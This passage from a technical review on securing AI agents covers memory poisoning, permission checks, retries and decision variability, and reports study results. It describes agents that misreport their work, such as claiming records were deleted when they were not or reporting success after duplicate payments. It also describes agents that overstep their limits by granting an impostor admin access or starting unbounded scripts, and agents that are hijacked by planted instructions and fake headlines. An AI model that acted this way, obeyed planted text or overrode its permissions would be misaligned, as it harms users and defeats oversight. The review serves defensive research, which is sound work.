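| Mem0 | 56.7% | 14.5% | 39.8% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% | 24.7% | 30.1% |

Four of the five systems stored some form of the basic text at least 97% of the time, so most of the differences between systems arose after storage. Graphiti, for example, stored the text but answered searches with short facts about relationships, which often left it out. When the agent obeyed the text, the memory system recorded that session too, and the extra records may have made the instruction look like established practice.

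When four areas of work shared one memory, four of the five systems let text planted in one area affect tasks in another, though less often than tasks in its own area. A long history of harmless conversations weakened the attack. After about 48 of them, the agent pursued the attacker's goal in at most 5.3% of later tasks, but 45% of the sequences that used Memora still included at least one successful attack.

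### Holding a fact and having permission to act on it

The office agent's note is evidence that someone claimed Harlow Paper had changed banks. The note is worth keeping, if only to prompt a phone call to the supplier, but it isn't permission to pay the new account. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, treats a record's origin and its authority to influence an action as separate properties. The survey found that research has concentrated more on storing and retrieving state than on governing or undoing it.

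Zhou and Zhang similarly distinguish evidence from authority. A trusted directory can supply the address of a recipient the user has approved, but an instruction in a document to copy in somebody else can't add that person to the approved list.

A stored record should therefore influence an action only under a permission that is still valid when the action takes effect. Let $G_t$ be the permissions in force at time $t$, and let $R(a)$ be the stored records that supply the arguments of action $a$. The software should allow $a$ only if

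$$\exists\, p \in G_t \ \text{ such that } \ a \in C(p) \ \text{ and } \ R(a) \subseteq S(p)$$

where $C(p)$ is the set of actions that permission $p$ covers and $S(p)$ is the set of records it accepts as sources. The office's permission covers payments of approved invoices and accepts account numbers only from the accounts database. The payment based on the note fails because the note is not in $S(p)$. If the permission has lapsed, even a payment based on the database fails.

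The agent must not be able to write to the list of permissions. Otherwise, it could read a saved note claiming that the finance director had approved the new account and add that approval to the list.

A permission can stop being valid before it expires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls this authorization decay, and gives the example of a token that remains usable after its task is complete. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after the facts it depended on had changed.

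Santos-Grueiro also tested what five models did when someone withdrew an approval partway through a task. Telling the models in time prevented nearly all unauthorized actions by three of them and fewer by the other two. Without notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they could have looked up the withdrawal. Santos-Grueiro therefore wants the service that carries out an action to check the permission in the same indivisible step.

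Scheduled agents especially need such a check because they run when no user is present and rely on stored approvals. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026), which examines eight coding agents, cites a flaw in Codex that kept an earlier approval in effect after the agent entered an attacker-controlled code repository.

### SPA: labels that last between requests

*SPA* describes a system that keeps labels on saved data. In its main example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from Acme and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a malicious instruction. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before.

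SPA stores each result as a value, a label and a description. The planner receives only the description, which gives the result's format, its meaning and the request that produced it. Tuesday's planner can therefore write a complete plan that includes retrieving Monday's invoice, without reading the invoice itself. Before any step runs, code looks up the invoice's label and tracks it through the plan. The account number from the invoice is still untrusted, so SPA rejects the plan if the payment tool requires trusted input.

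To test this, SPA's developers split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests, where later requests depended on earlier results. They planted the attacks at the start of each conversation and used GPT-5.4 nano both to plan and to read untrusted text.

| Version | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No label checks, planner sees saved values | 65.9% | 0.6% |
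| No label checks, planner sees descriptions only | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Label checks, planner sees descriptions only | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Hiding the saved values reduced performance by only 3.4 percentage points. With label checks on, later plans still retrieved an available result 89.9% of the time. The checks reduced performance much more, stopping about 45% of runs, mainly because legitimate plans passed outside data to tools that required trusted input.

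The attack results are much less informative, because attacks almost never succeeded even without label checks. The developers acknowledge that AgentDojo's attack only weakly tests delayed poisoning. SPA had rejected the plan in two of the runs recorded as successful attacks with the checks on.

SPA's labels would stop the payment to the account in the week-old note. Like FIDES's labels, they could also stop a correct payment that depends on an invoice number from an email. SPA has no way to endorse the number, and its developers leave endorsement to future work.

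Saved data must also keep its confidentiality label. In an example from *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast on one day and uses it three days later in an operations report. If the forecast loses its label in between, the software can't determine who may read the report.

### Shared and separate memory in Agents of Chaos

Giving each source its own memory, as IsolateGPT does for each app, would keep a supplier's text out of unrelated work. But an agent that has no record of other sessions may repeat an action or trust someone it has already identified as an impostor, and both failures occurred in a live experiment.

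*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes two weeks in February 2026 during which 20 AI researchers tried to make a group of agents fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, using either Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus. They had memory files, email accounts and shell access, and they talked to people and each other on Discord, a chat service. The set-up went against OpenClaw's advice not to let untrusted people contact an agent directly. The study is a collection of individual cases, so it shows that these failures can happen but not how often.

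In one case, state was shared too widely. A researcher who didn't own the agent persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the chat server, and the agent saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added "holidays" with special rules. The agent refused to follow the rules about half the time, but eventually complied in every case after the researcher reworded them. It tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. It also passed the link to other agents without being asked.

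The software would have to label the text each time it loaded the document, not just when the agent saved the link, because the researcher changed the document afterwards.

In another case, separating conversations hid a useful warning from the agent. A researcher changed their display name to match the owner's. In the original channel, the agent checked the account's permanent ID and refused. The researcher then opened a private channel, where the agent couldn't see the earlier conversation. There it accepted the false name, deleted its memory files, and gave the researcher administrative access. Sharing the whole conversation would have preserved the warning but also carried over everything else people had written there. The new session needed only the owner's permanent ID, stored where outsiders couldn't change it.

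Sometimes an even smaller record is enough. One agent kept replying to emails it had already answered. Its operators eventually restricted it to unread messages, so the mailbox's read marks served as a record of finished work.

Some requests in the study also had permanent effects. When someone other than the owner asked an agent to monitor a file, it started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. Two other agents kept a growing memory file for an outsider who asked them to remember their conversations. In a separate case, the agent that started the scripts removed researchers' names from its memory files and said the record was gone, although the names were still in its current context. To delete a record fully, software has to find every copy and stop every job that depends on it.

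### Two purchasing agents and a one-item limit

Zhou and Zhang give an example in which separate state breaks a purchase limit. A user authorizes an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates the job to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one. Each can stay within its own limit while together they buy two items, one more than the user authorized.

A shared counter doesn't solve the problem if the agents read it and update it in separate steps:

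| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Items left on the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the counter | | 1 |
| 2 | | Reads the counter | 1 |
| 3 | Buys an item and sets the counter to 0 | | 0 |
| 4 | | Buys an item and sets the counter to 0 | 0 |

The shared record has to check the limit and reserve the item in one indivisible step:

```
reserve(permission, operation):
    without allowing any other change in between:
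        refuse if the permission has been withdrawn
        refuse if no items are left
        subtract one from the items left
        record the operation as reserved
```

If agent A reserves the item first, agent B's request fails before it contacts a shop. Neither agent has to see what the other has read. *Agent libOS* distinguishes this kind of reservation from a preliminary check, which can reject an operation that exceeds the limit but doesn't reserve anything for an operation within it.

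*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CapLease, a system that works this way. It identifies a permission by the exact action, the user's confirmation and the number of uses allowed. A second agent that asks for a new token under the same confirmation gets the existing record, with no additional uses. In 12,000 tests, the researchers killed and restarted the software at various points. No agent exceeded its limit, and when the outside service could recognize repeated requests, no action happened twice. An ordinary ledger on a server gave the same protection, so the essential part is the lasting shared record.

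### Retries after a lost reply

A single agent can also exceed a limit. If the bank makes a payment but its reply never arrives, the agent sees a timeout and may try again. Xu and colleagues ran 10,152 tests with uncertain outcomes, and agents proposed the same action again in 39.8% of them. The rate was 58% when the reply had been lost. Single-use tokens don't prevent the second payment if the system issues a new token for each attempt.

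Checking whether the payment went through before retrying sometimes prevents a duplicate. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models with simulated services such as billing and email. Frontier models told to act exactly once duplicated an action in 0.5% of tests when it had finished and only the reply was missing. They duplicated it in 56% of tests when the original request was still in progress, because they found no sign of it and tried again.

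Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem. Until a delayed request takes effect, the agent can't distinguish it from one that never will. To finish the task, the agent has to resend a request that will never take effect, so it will also resend a delayed one if the delay is long enough. Waiting before resending is safe only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

The remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across attempts. The service carries out each key's request at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. When every action accepted a key, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key on the first attempt or changed it on a retry. When software attached the keys instead, 99% of tasks finished with every action done exactly once.

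The office's payment broker could use the invoice number as its key if each invoice needs only one payment. It also helps that the broker ignores the agent's reports, because agents in Li's tests reported success in 90% of the cases where they had duplicated an action.

Agents may also word a request differently when they retry it. Xu and colleagues wrote rules for each tool to recognize equivalent requests, which reduced the share that escaped detection from 13.9% to 0.9%.

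### Withdrawing permission after sending a request

Suppose the user cancels the purchase while agent A is waiting for the shop's reply. Withdrawing the agent's credential prevents new requests, but it doesn't cancel the one already sent. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording the outcome as unknown and treating the item as possibly bought until the shop confirms either way. If the system released the reservation before then, agent B could buy a second item under a later permission.

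Zhou and Zhang's example blocks any retry after the permission is withdrawn. CapLease blocks the action only if the permission is withdrawn before the system has prepared it. After that, recovery continues with the same key. Reusing the key prevents a duplicate, but if the first request never reached the shop, the retry buys something the user has already cancelled. For purchases, it would be safer to block the retry and ask the shop for the order's status, if the shop can supply it.

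*Cordon* (2026) reduces the problem by holding irreversible actions in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. An action still in the outbox is much easier to cancel than one already sent. However, some tasks cannot continue until an irreversible action returns a result, such as the order number needed to book a delivery.

### Local content and a shared log of effects

A practical compromise is for each agent to keep its own notes, source text and labels, while all agents share a small log of their effects on the outside world. For the office, an entry might contain:

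| Field | Permitted content |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay an invoice, identified by number |
| Permission | The approval's identifier and remaining uses |
| Status | Reserved, sent, completed, failed or unknown |
| Time | When the status last changed |

Code fills in these fields from the request and the bank's response. There is no field for free text, so the log can't carry an instruction from a supplier's email to another agent. Before paying, an agent asks whether the invoice is available and receives only yes or no. The log has to include actions that are pending or whose outcome is unknown, because a list of completed payments would miss one still on its way to the bank.

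*LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer log that records each proposed action before execution, so separate checkers can stop the action. After a failure, the agent can use a model to analyse its own history and recover. On one benchmark, the system stopped every unwanted action by the tested model and reduced utility by only 3%. But a log that contains outside text can spread an attacker's instructions to a model that reads it, just as a shared memory can.

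Even with the small log, a hijacked agent could reserve every invoice and prevent the others from paying, so reservations need limits. An agent that can query any invoice can also learn which suppliers the office has paid. The Discord agent could not have learned about the impostor from a payment log. It would have needed another shared record, such as a list of blocked account IDs, but any agent that could add to that list could also block legitimate users.

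## How isolation changes the variability of an agent's decisions

Isolation can make an agent's decisions steadier because the agent reads fewer sources that could change them. It can also leave the decisions exactly as variable as before, depending on why they varied.

Suppose the office agent has to decide whether to pay Harlow Paper's invoice today or hold it for a person to check. The mailbox contains nothing unusual on calm days, but on alarming days it contains an email warning that someone is forging Harlow Paper's invoices. Decision volatility includes both run-to-run variation, where the agent may pay in one run and hold in the next on the same inputs, and source sensitivity, where it may pay more often on calm days than on alarming ones.

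The results of those decisions vary for other reasons too. The office loses the full payment if an invoice is forged and nothing if it is genuine, so losses can swing from month to month even when the agent behaves the same way. This matters because much of the available evidence comes from agents that trade shares, and share prices move whatever the agent does.

### Splitting the variance in two

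Let $X$ be 1 if the agent pays and 0 if it holds, and let $S$ be the condition of the source, calm or alarming. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(X \mid S)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[X \mid S])$$

The first term, the average variance within each source condition, measures run-to-run variation. The second term, the variance between the conditions' averages, measures source sensitivity. A yes-or-no decision with probability $p$ of "yes" has variance $p(1-p)$.

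Suppose the agent pays in 90% of runs when the mailbox is calm and 30% when it is alarming, and each condition occurs half the time. The variance of the decision is 0.09 in the calm condition and 0.21 in the alarming one, which averages 0.15. The two payment rates lie 0.3 above and below their mean of 0.6, so the variance between conditions is 0.3², or 0.09. The total variance is therefore 0.24.

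Now the office isolates the decision from the mailbox. The table shows two possible results, along with an agent that follows any suggestion in the mailbox.

| Agent | Pays when calm / alarming | Run-to-run variance | Source variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the mailbox | 90% / 30% | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Isolated and unsure | 60% / 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Isolated and confident | 90% / 90% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
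| Always follows the mailbox | 100% / 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Isolation removes the source variance in both cases, but it reduces the total variance only if the remaining evidence is enough to answer the question. If the invoice and the supplier's record leave the agent in doubt, its decisions vary as much as before, though the variation no longer depends on the mailbox's contents.

Noninterference limits only the second term, the source variance. If a source can shift the probability of payment by at most $\delta$, that variance is at most $\delta^2/4$. In the example, $\delta$ is 0.6 and the source variance reaches this maximum, 0.09. Reducing $\delta$ to 0.1 would cap it at 0.0025.

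The most consistent agent in the table is not necessarily the best. If the warning about forged invoices is true, the confident isolated agent pays 90% of the forgeries. Sensitivity to a source can improve or worsen an agent's decisions, depending on whether the source is true.

### How much identical runs differ

A comparison between two agent designs means little unless we know how much one design's results vary between runs. Su, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *ReFold* while testing ways to shorten a coding agent's context. They ran seven configurations twice on the same 50 software tasks, with the model's temperature set to 0 so it always chose the most likely next word. The runs still differed, because a server that processes several requests together doesn't always produce identical output.

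In six of the seven pairs, the number of solved tasks changed by one to three. In the seventh it changed by eight. These net changes hide larger differences, because some tasks succeeded only in the first run and others only in the second. Four of the seven pairs illustrate this:

| Configuration | Solved in run 1 | Solved in run 2 | Solved in only one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 37 | 39 | 8 |
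| ReFold's compressed history | 39 | 37 | 8 |
| Older history summarized, small context | 38 | 35 | 7 |
| Older tool results hidden, small context | 17 | 25 | 18 |

Pairs of runs like these are enough to estimate run-to-run variance. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$, the outcomes of two independent runs differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the variance. With the full history, outcomes differed on 8 of 50 tasks (16%), so the average variance is about 0.08. With older tool results hidden, outcomes differed on 36% of tasks, so the average variance is about 0.18.

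The agent that saw the least of its past tool results was the least consistent. This evidence comes from only one pair of runs, in a configuration that often ran out of context space, and the runs hid results by age rather than by source. Still, it shows that removing text from the context can make an agent less consistent.

Su and colleagues treat a difference of up to four tasks between two designs as noise. A test of isolation that ran each design once on 50 tasks would also be unable to distinguish a difference that small from noise. The figures also measure success rather than decisions, and two runs can fix the same bug through quite different actions.

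Trading results also vary between runs. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested six models on historical US share prices. Two runs of the same model over the same period with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. By comparison, the best and worst models' average returns in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. In the runs that hid company names, the seed also determined each stock's alias, so the inputs differed slightly. Reruns with the same seed, made after small code changes, still differed by 5.4 points.

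How much an agent's results vary between runs depends heavily on the model. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had models trade 20 large US stocks over four months, with three runs each. The standard deviation of returns across runs was about 0.3 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 3.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but a gap this large suggests that a developer who wants steadier results should compare models before redesigning the agent.

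### Isolating a research agent from its own history

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, studied a different kind of isolation. They found that web research agents judge search results less objectively when the results come from the agent's own query. To measure this, they gave models the same results either as the output of a search the model had just made or as reference material from outside.

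Separating search results from GPT-4.1's history made the model more likely to reject them, whether or not they were useful. In 245 cases, the results were irrelevant and the right decision was to search again. GPT-4.1 did so 20% of the time when the search was its own and 59% of the time when the results came from outside. In another 209 cases, one of the results was worth opening. GPT-4.1 opened a page 98% of the time when the search was its own and 86% of the time when the results came from outside.

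This is a case of source sensitivity in which the source is the agent's own history. Zhang and colleagues therefore built an agent that sends search results to a separate filter, which receives the task, the query and the results but not the agent's earlier reasoning. On 50 questions with GPT-4o, the agent averaged 9.8 searches per question with no filter, 8.9 with an ordinary filter that shared its history, and 7.6 with the isolated filter.

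That gain in efficiency doesn't show that the agent became more consistent. Suppose an agent makes exactly ten searches in every run. After a change, it makes three in half of its runs and twelve in the other half. Its average falls to 7.5, but its behaviour has become much less predictable. Measuring volatility requires looking at the spread across repeated runs of the same question. The filter also left the agent's outside sources in place, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of separating a mailbox from a database.

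### Trading agents with fewer sources

Several trading studies do remove an outside source and measure what happens. They disagree about the effect on returns.

*TRUSTTRADE* (Li, Gonsalves and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on Apple, Google and Nvidia shares in the first quarter of 2024. An analyst agent that saw only market data earned 33.1%, with a maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) of 9.1%. Adding company accounts, news and social sentiment reduced its return and increased its drawdown. Li and colleagues conclude that simply combining sources adds noise. They may be right, but three stocks over three months are weak evidence, and in a rising market an agent that never sees bad news can also do well by luck.

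The same study measures stability within a single run as how often an agent's view at each stage matches its final action. The 19 people who did the same task mostly kept to their early judgements, while the models often reversed theirs at the last stage. Li and colleagues improved the match by having several models gather information independently and keeping what the models agreed on. An agent could score well on this measure and still be erratic across runs if it started each run with a different view and kept to it.

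StockBench points the other way. Chen and colleagues removed the news and then the company fundamentals, such as market value and dividends:

| Inputs | Kimi-K2 return | GPT-OSS-120B return |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.9% | −1.2% |
| No news | 1.4% | −1.2% |
| No news or fundamentals | 0.6% | −3.4% |

Chance could easily explain the full declines of 1.3 points for Kimi-K2 and 2.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B, which the paper takes as confirmation that both sources matter. The standard deviation between runs was 1.7 points for Kimi-K2 and 3.9 points for GPT-OSS-120B. If each row averages three runs, the standard error of the difference between two rows is about 1.4 and 3.2 points, respectively, which is larger than each model's decline.

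Wang's experiment is the most informative of the three. It used GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash in three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. Each model traded each period with three seeds, first with the normal headlines, then with none, and then with other companies' headlines. That gave 18 matched pairs for each change to the headlines.

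| Change to the news | Change in total return, in points (95% interval) | Change in five-day return per decision, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | −0.3 (−3.4 to 2.7) | +0.09 (−0.08 to 0.24) |
| Swapped between companies | −2.2 (−5.3 to 1.1) | +0.15 (−0.05 to 0.38) |

The second column compares each traded stock with the market as a whole. Neither change made the decisions measurably worse, although the intervals include a loss of several points in total return. In the normal runs, the agents cited the news as the reason for 29% of their decisions. In the wider study, every model that traded actively was more likely to buy a stock with favourable headlines. The news therefore influenced what the agents bought without improving their choices, and removing a source does the least harm when this is the case.

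However, removing the news did not make the portfolios steadier. The yearly volatility of returns changed by +0.7 points (interval −0.6 to 1.9), and the worst five-day loss was 0.8 points larger (interval 0.2 to 1.5). This may be because the agents held slightly more of their money in shares, though that difference could be chance.

These are measures of investment risk, and they can change even when an agent decides as consistently as before. In another of Wang's tests, the prompt included an instruction to keep 30% in cash when markets looked uncertain or unfavourable. This instruction cut the share of money in stocks by 30.3 points and the maximum drawdown by 9.4 points, even though Luna still had all its sources. To measure decision volatility, a researcher would have to compare how often the three seeds produced the same trade with and without the news.

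### Fewer stocks to trade

StockBench also contains a rough test of narrower permissions. Chen and colleagues varied the number of stocks an agent could trade and ran each setting three times. Each cell shows the average and standard deviation of returns across runs.

| Stocks available | Kimi-K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −4.6% (0.7) | −5.7% (0.3) |
| 10 | 3.2% (0.6) | 2.5% (0.4) |
| 20 | 1.9% (1.7) | −0.4% (3.9) |
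| 30 | −0.5% (1.2) | −0.9% (3.9) |

Returns varied much less with five or ten stocks than with 20 or 30, especially for GPT-OSS-120B. This is partly because two agents that choose at random from five stocks will often hold the same ones, so their returns will be similar even if neither has a consistent strategy. An agent with fewer stocks also has less news to read, so the test changes its data and its permissions together.

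Both models lost the most with five stocks, though probably because of which five they were. Having few options can make an agent lose money consistently.

### A hoax that reaches hundreds of agents

An easily manipulated agent can look dependable if it makes the same decision in repeated runs. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three models a position in a single stock and then showed them a fake headline. All three sold the entire position. They did the same after reading the fake press release that in 2000 cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes.

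An agent that always sells after such a headline and otherwise always holds has no run-to-run variation in that decision, so a developer who repeated the test with the same headline would get the same answer every time. All of the decision's volatility comes from the source, as with the agent in the first table that always follows the mailbox. The developer would have to change the headline to see how easily an outsider can control the decision.

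Source sensitivity is also more dangerous when many agents read the same source. Suppose $n$ agents read the same mailbox and, apart from that, decide independently. The share of them that act, $\bar{X}_n$, has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{X}_n) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(X \mid S)]}{n} + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[X \mid S])$$

A single agent's decision is equally variable with or without isolation, but a large group of isolated agents varies much less. As the number of agents grows, their random differences average out, but their shared response to the source does not. With 400 copies of the agent that pays 90% or 30% of the time, depending on the source, the share that pays still has a variance of about 0.09, because the source shifts every copy's probability of paying in the same direction. With 400 copies of the isolated agent, which pays 60% of the time, the variance falls to 0.0006.

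Wang and Saxena simulated the effect of such a shared response on a market. With 400 agents that decided as the tested models had, one fake headline crashed the market in every simulation. Each agent sold its whole position in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle.

Isolating the agents from news would not prevent every crash, because they also share price data, which a trading agent can hardly work without. In a second simulation, with no attacker, the agents sold because prices were falling. Their selling deepened a 9.2% crash, the size of the one in 2010, to 17.3%.

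The pause that US exchanges apply to fast-moving large stocks never started in 300 simulations with the fake headline. Two controls outside the model removed both effects: an automatic halt that froze orders without waiting for the model, and a hard limit on losses. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published trading designs. None described such a halt, and none checked both where a report came from and whether other sources confirmed it.

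### A proved limit on the influence of text

A trading agent can also keep reading news but limit how much the news can change its decisions. *Track or Follow?* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses a weekly portfolio from the 100 most heavily traded companies in the S&P 500 index. Models read each news item and answer multiple-choice questions about it, such as whether an event will help or harm the company. The system records a probability for each answer, so no free text passes between its parts. Ordinary code then sets every position in the portfolio.

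The code calculates two scores for each stock $i$. The trusted score $L_i^T$ comes from prices, company accounts and economic data. The text score $L_i^W$ comes from news and policy items. The code combines them as

$$L_i = L_i^T + \mathrm{clip}_{\kappa}(L_i^W)$$

where $\mathrm{clip}_{\kappa}$ cuts off any part of the text score outside the range from $-\kappa$ to $\kappa$. The limit $\kappa$ is twice the standard deviation of the trusted scores across all stocks that week.

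By itself, that limit is loose. A swing from one extreme to the other covers four standard deviations, enough to lift a stock from near the bottom of the list to near the top. Three further rules therefore limit what a changed score can do:

- Text can bring a stock into the portfolio only if the trusted data rank it in the top 30.
- Text can't remove a stock that the trusted data rank in the top 10, unless a serious company filing or an abnormal price movement also indicates a problem.
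- Text can't make any holding larger than the trusted data would allow.

A planted story could therefore get the system to buy the stock ranked 25th but not the one ranked 40th. Feng and colleagues prove that the limits hold whatever the text contains and whichever model reads it, as long as the attacker can't also manipulate prices. They also simulated a reader that pushed every score as far as it could in the harmful direction, and it broke none of the limits in 8,912 checks.

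Attacks often worked within the limits, although planted instructions to AI readers never got a stock into the portfolio in 173 attempts. Invented facts succeeded 22.5% of the time and fake press releases 31.5%. Attacks meant to remove a holding or cut it by half succeeded 57% of the time. In terms of the variance formula, the design caps source sensitivity, but it remains high for stocks near the cut-off. The system should also vary less from run to run than an agent that writes out its decision, because it uses the model's probabilities instead of one randomly chosen answer.

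Attacks that promoted a stock succeeded 10.5% of the time when a model read each item individually and 0.1% of the time when it read all of a stock's items together. The attacks on the combined reader failed because the code, which learns from past results how much weight to give the text, had learned to give that reader's good news positive weight in only 1% of weeks. Reversing the sign of that weight raised the success rate to 21.9%, so the 0.1% rate is weak evidence against separating the items. Reading items individually had one clear advantage, because 88% of successful attacks could be traced to the planted item through the system's records.

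Limiting the text's influence probably reduced this system's performance very little. The models' judgements matched the market's reaction to an event reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.119, but much of the news appeared after the price had already moved. When the reaction was measured from the first trade after publication, the correlation fell to 0.023. Feng and colleagues found no sign that the models' judgements improved the weekly choice of stocks. The same limits would reduce performance more in a job where text carries information that nothing else provides.

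### Steady agents that are wrong

An agent can reach the same wrong answer every time. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran an agent ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for facts. It answered 64 questions correctly in all ten runs and 23 incorrectly in all ten. Taking the majority answer from several runs would not have corrected any of those 23.

Mehta and Datta also measured how much the number of steps varied between runs of the same question. The number tended to vary less on questions where the runs had retrieved similar text, with a correlation of −0.63. This is some indirect evidence that isolation, by controlling what an agent reads, might make its behaviour more uniform. However, the correlation could also arise because easy questions lead to both similar searches and similar numbers of steps.

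The researchers then tried to reduce the variability of the agent's decisions directly. Partway through some runs, they told the agent to commit to a strategy before continuing. In other runs, they gave it a neutral passage of the same length for comparison.

| Version | Variation in number of steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral passage | 0.132 | 90.2% |
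| Instruction to commit | 0.095 | 90.8% |

The instruction reduced variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) by 28% compared with the neutral passage and by 15% compared with the standard agent, though the 15% reduction could be due to chance. Neither comparison showed a gain in accuracy.

Single-shot planning commits an agent to a plan even earlier. But the planner is a model, and it may write a different program when given the same request again. Fixing the plan therefore moves some of the run-to-run variation to the planning step, where a person or software could check the plan before the agent acts.

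Written instructions about separation are a weaker measure. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) compared three versions of the context for agents in customer support, healthcare claims and legal drafting. The first had vague instructions and little supporting information. The second had a clear role, well-described tools and relevant documents. The third added refusal rules, confirmation steps and instructions to keep untrusted text separate. Average scores were 3.15 for the first version, 5.49 for the second and 5.16 for the third. Critical failures per 25-turn conversation averaged 4.11, 1.33 and 1.56, respectively.

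Clear organization brought most of the improvement, and the additional safeguards slightly lowered the score. Bousetouane's company makes the software that did the scoring, so an independent test would be useful. The figures are also averages, so they don't show whether an agent's scores became more or less uniform.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to run the same agent many times with and without isolated sources and permissions and compare how much its decisions vary. Such an experiment could be modeled on the office agent.

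The experiment needs four versions of the agent, so that researchers can distinguish the effect of separate contexts from the effect of narrow permissions:

| | Broad permissions | Narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared context** | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| **Separate contexts** | Version 3 | Version 4 |

Each version would handle the same 50 invoices under four mailbox conditions: ordinary mail, a true warning of forgery, a false warning, and no mail at all. With 20 runs of each combination, the experiment would need 16,000 runs.

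To measure how isolation affects variability, everything else has to stay fixed. Mehta and Datta suggest replaying the same retrieved documents in every run, so that any remaining differences come from the model's reasoning. Server load also has to stay the same. In one of Su and colleagues' tests, an agent solved 38 of 50 tasks when 8 sessions shared the server but only 7 when 48 sessions shared it, largely because tasks ran out of time.

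Researchers should record the calls an agent proposes separately from the calls the software carries out. A permission check that blocks every payment would reduce the variance of completed payments to zero, even if the agent proposed paying a different account each time. Narrow permissions may well make an agent's effects more uniform without making its decisions any steadier, and researchers could detect this only by comparing the two records.

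Payments can also differ in account and amount, so a single yes-or-no variable isn't enough. The researchers could treat each possible action as a separate yes-or-no variable and add up the variances. The sum is the probability that two runs choose different actions, and it divides into a run-to-run part and a source part as before.

The analysis also has to correct for chance. Suppose an isolated agent pays 60% of the time whatever the mailbox contains. In 20 runs under each of two conditions, it might pay 13 times under one and 11 under the other. A simple calculation would treat that difference as source sensitivity. On average, it would give a source variance of 0.006 when the true value is zero. The researchers can estimate this error from the variation within each condition and subtract it.

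Finally, they need to know which invoices are genuine. An agent that holds payments after a true warning and ignores a false one is usefully sensitive to its source. One that responds equally to both is easy to manipulate, and one that responds to neither will keep paying forged invoices. The variance alone can't distinguish an agent that responds only to true warnings from one that responds to both kinds, so the results should also include the share of correct decisions under each mailbox condition.
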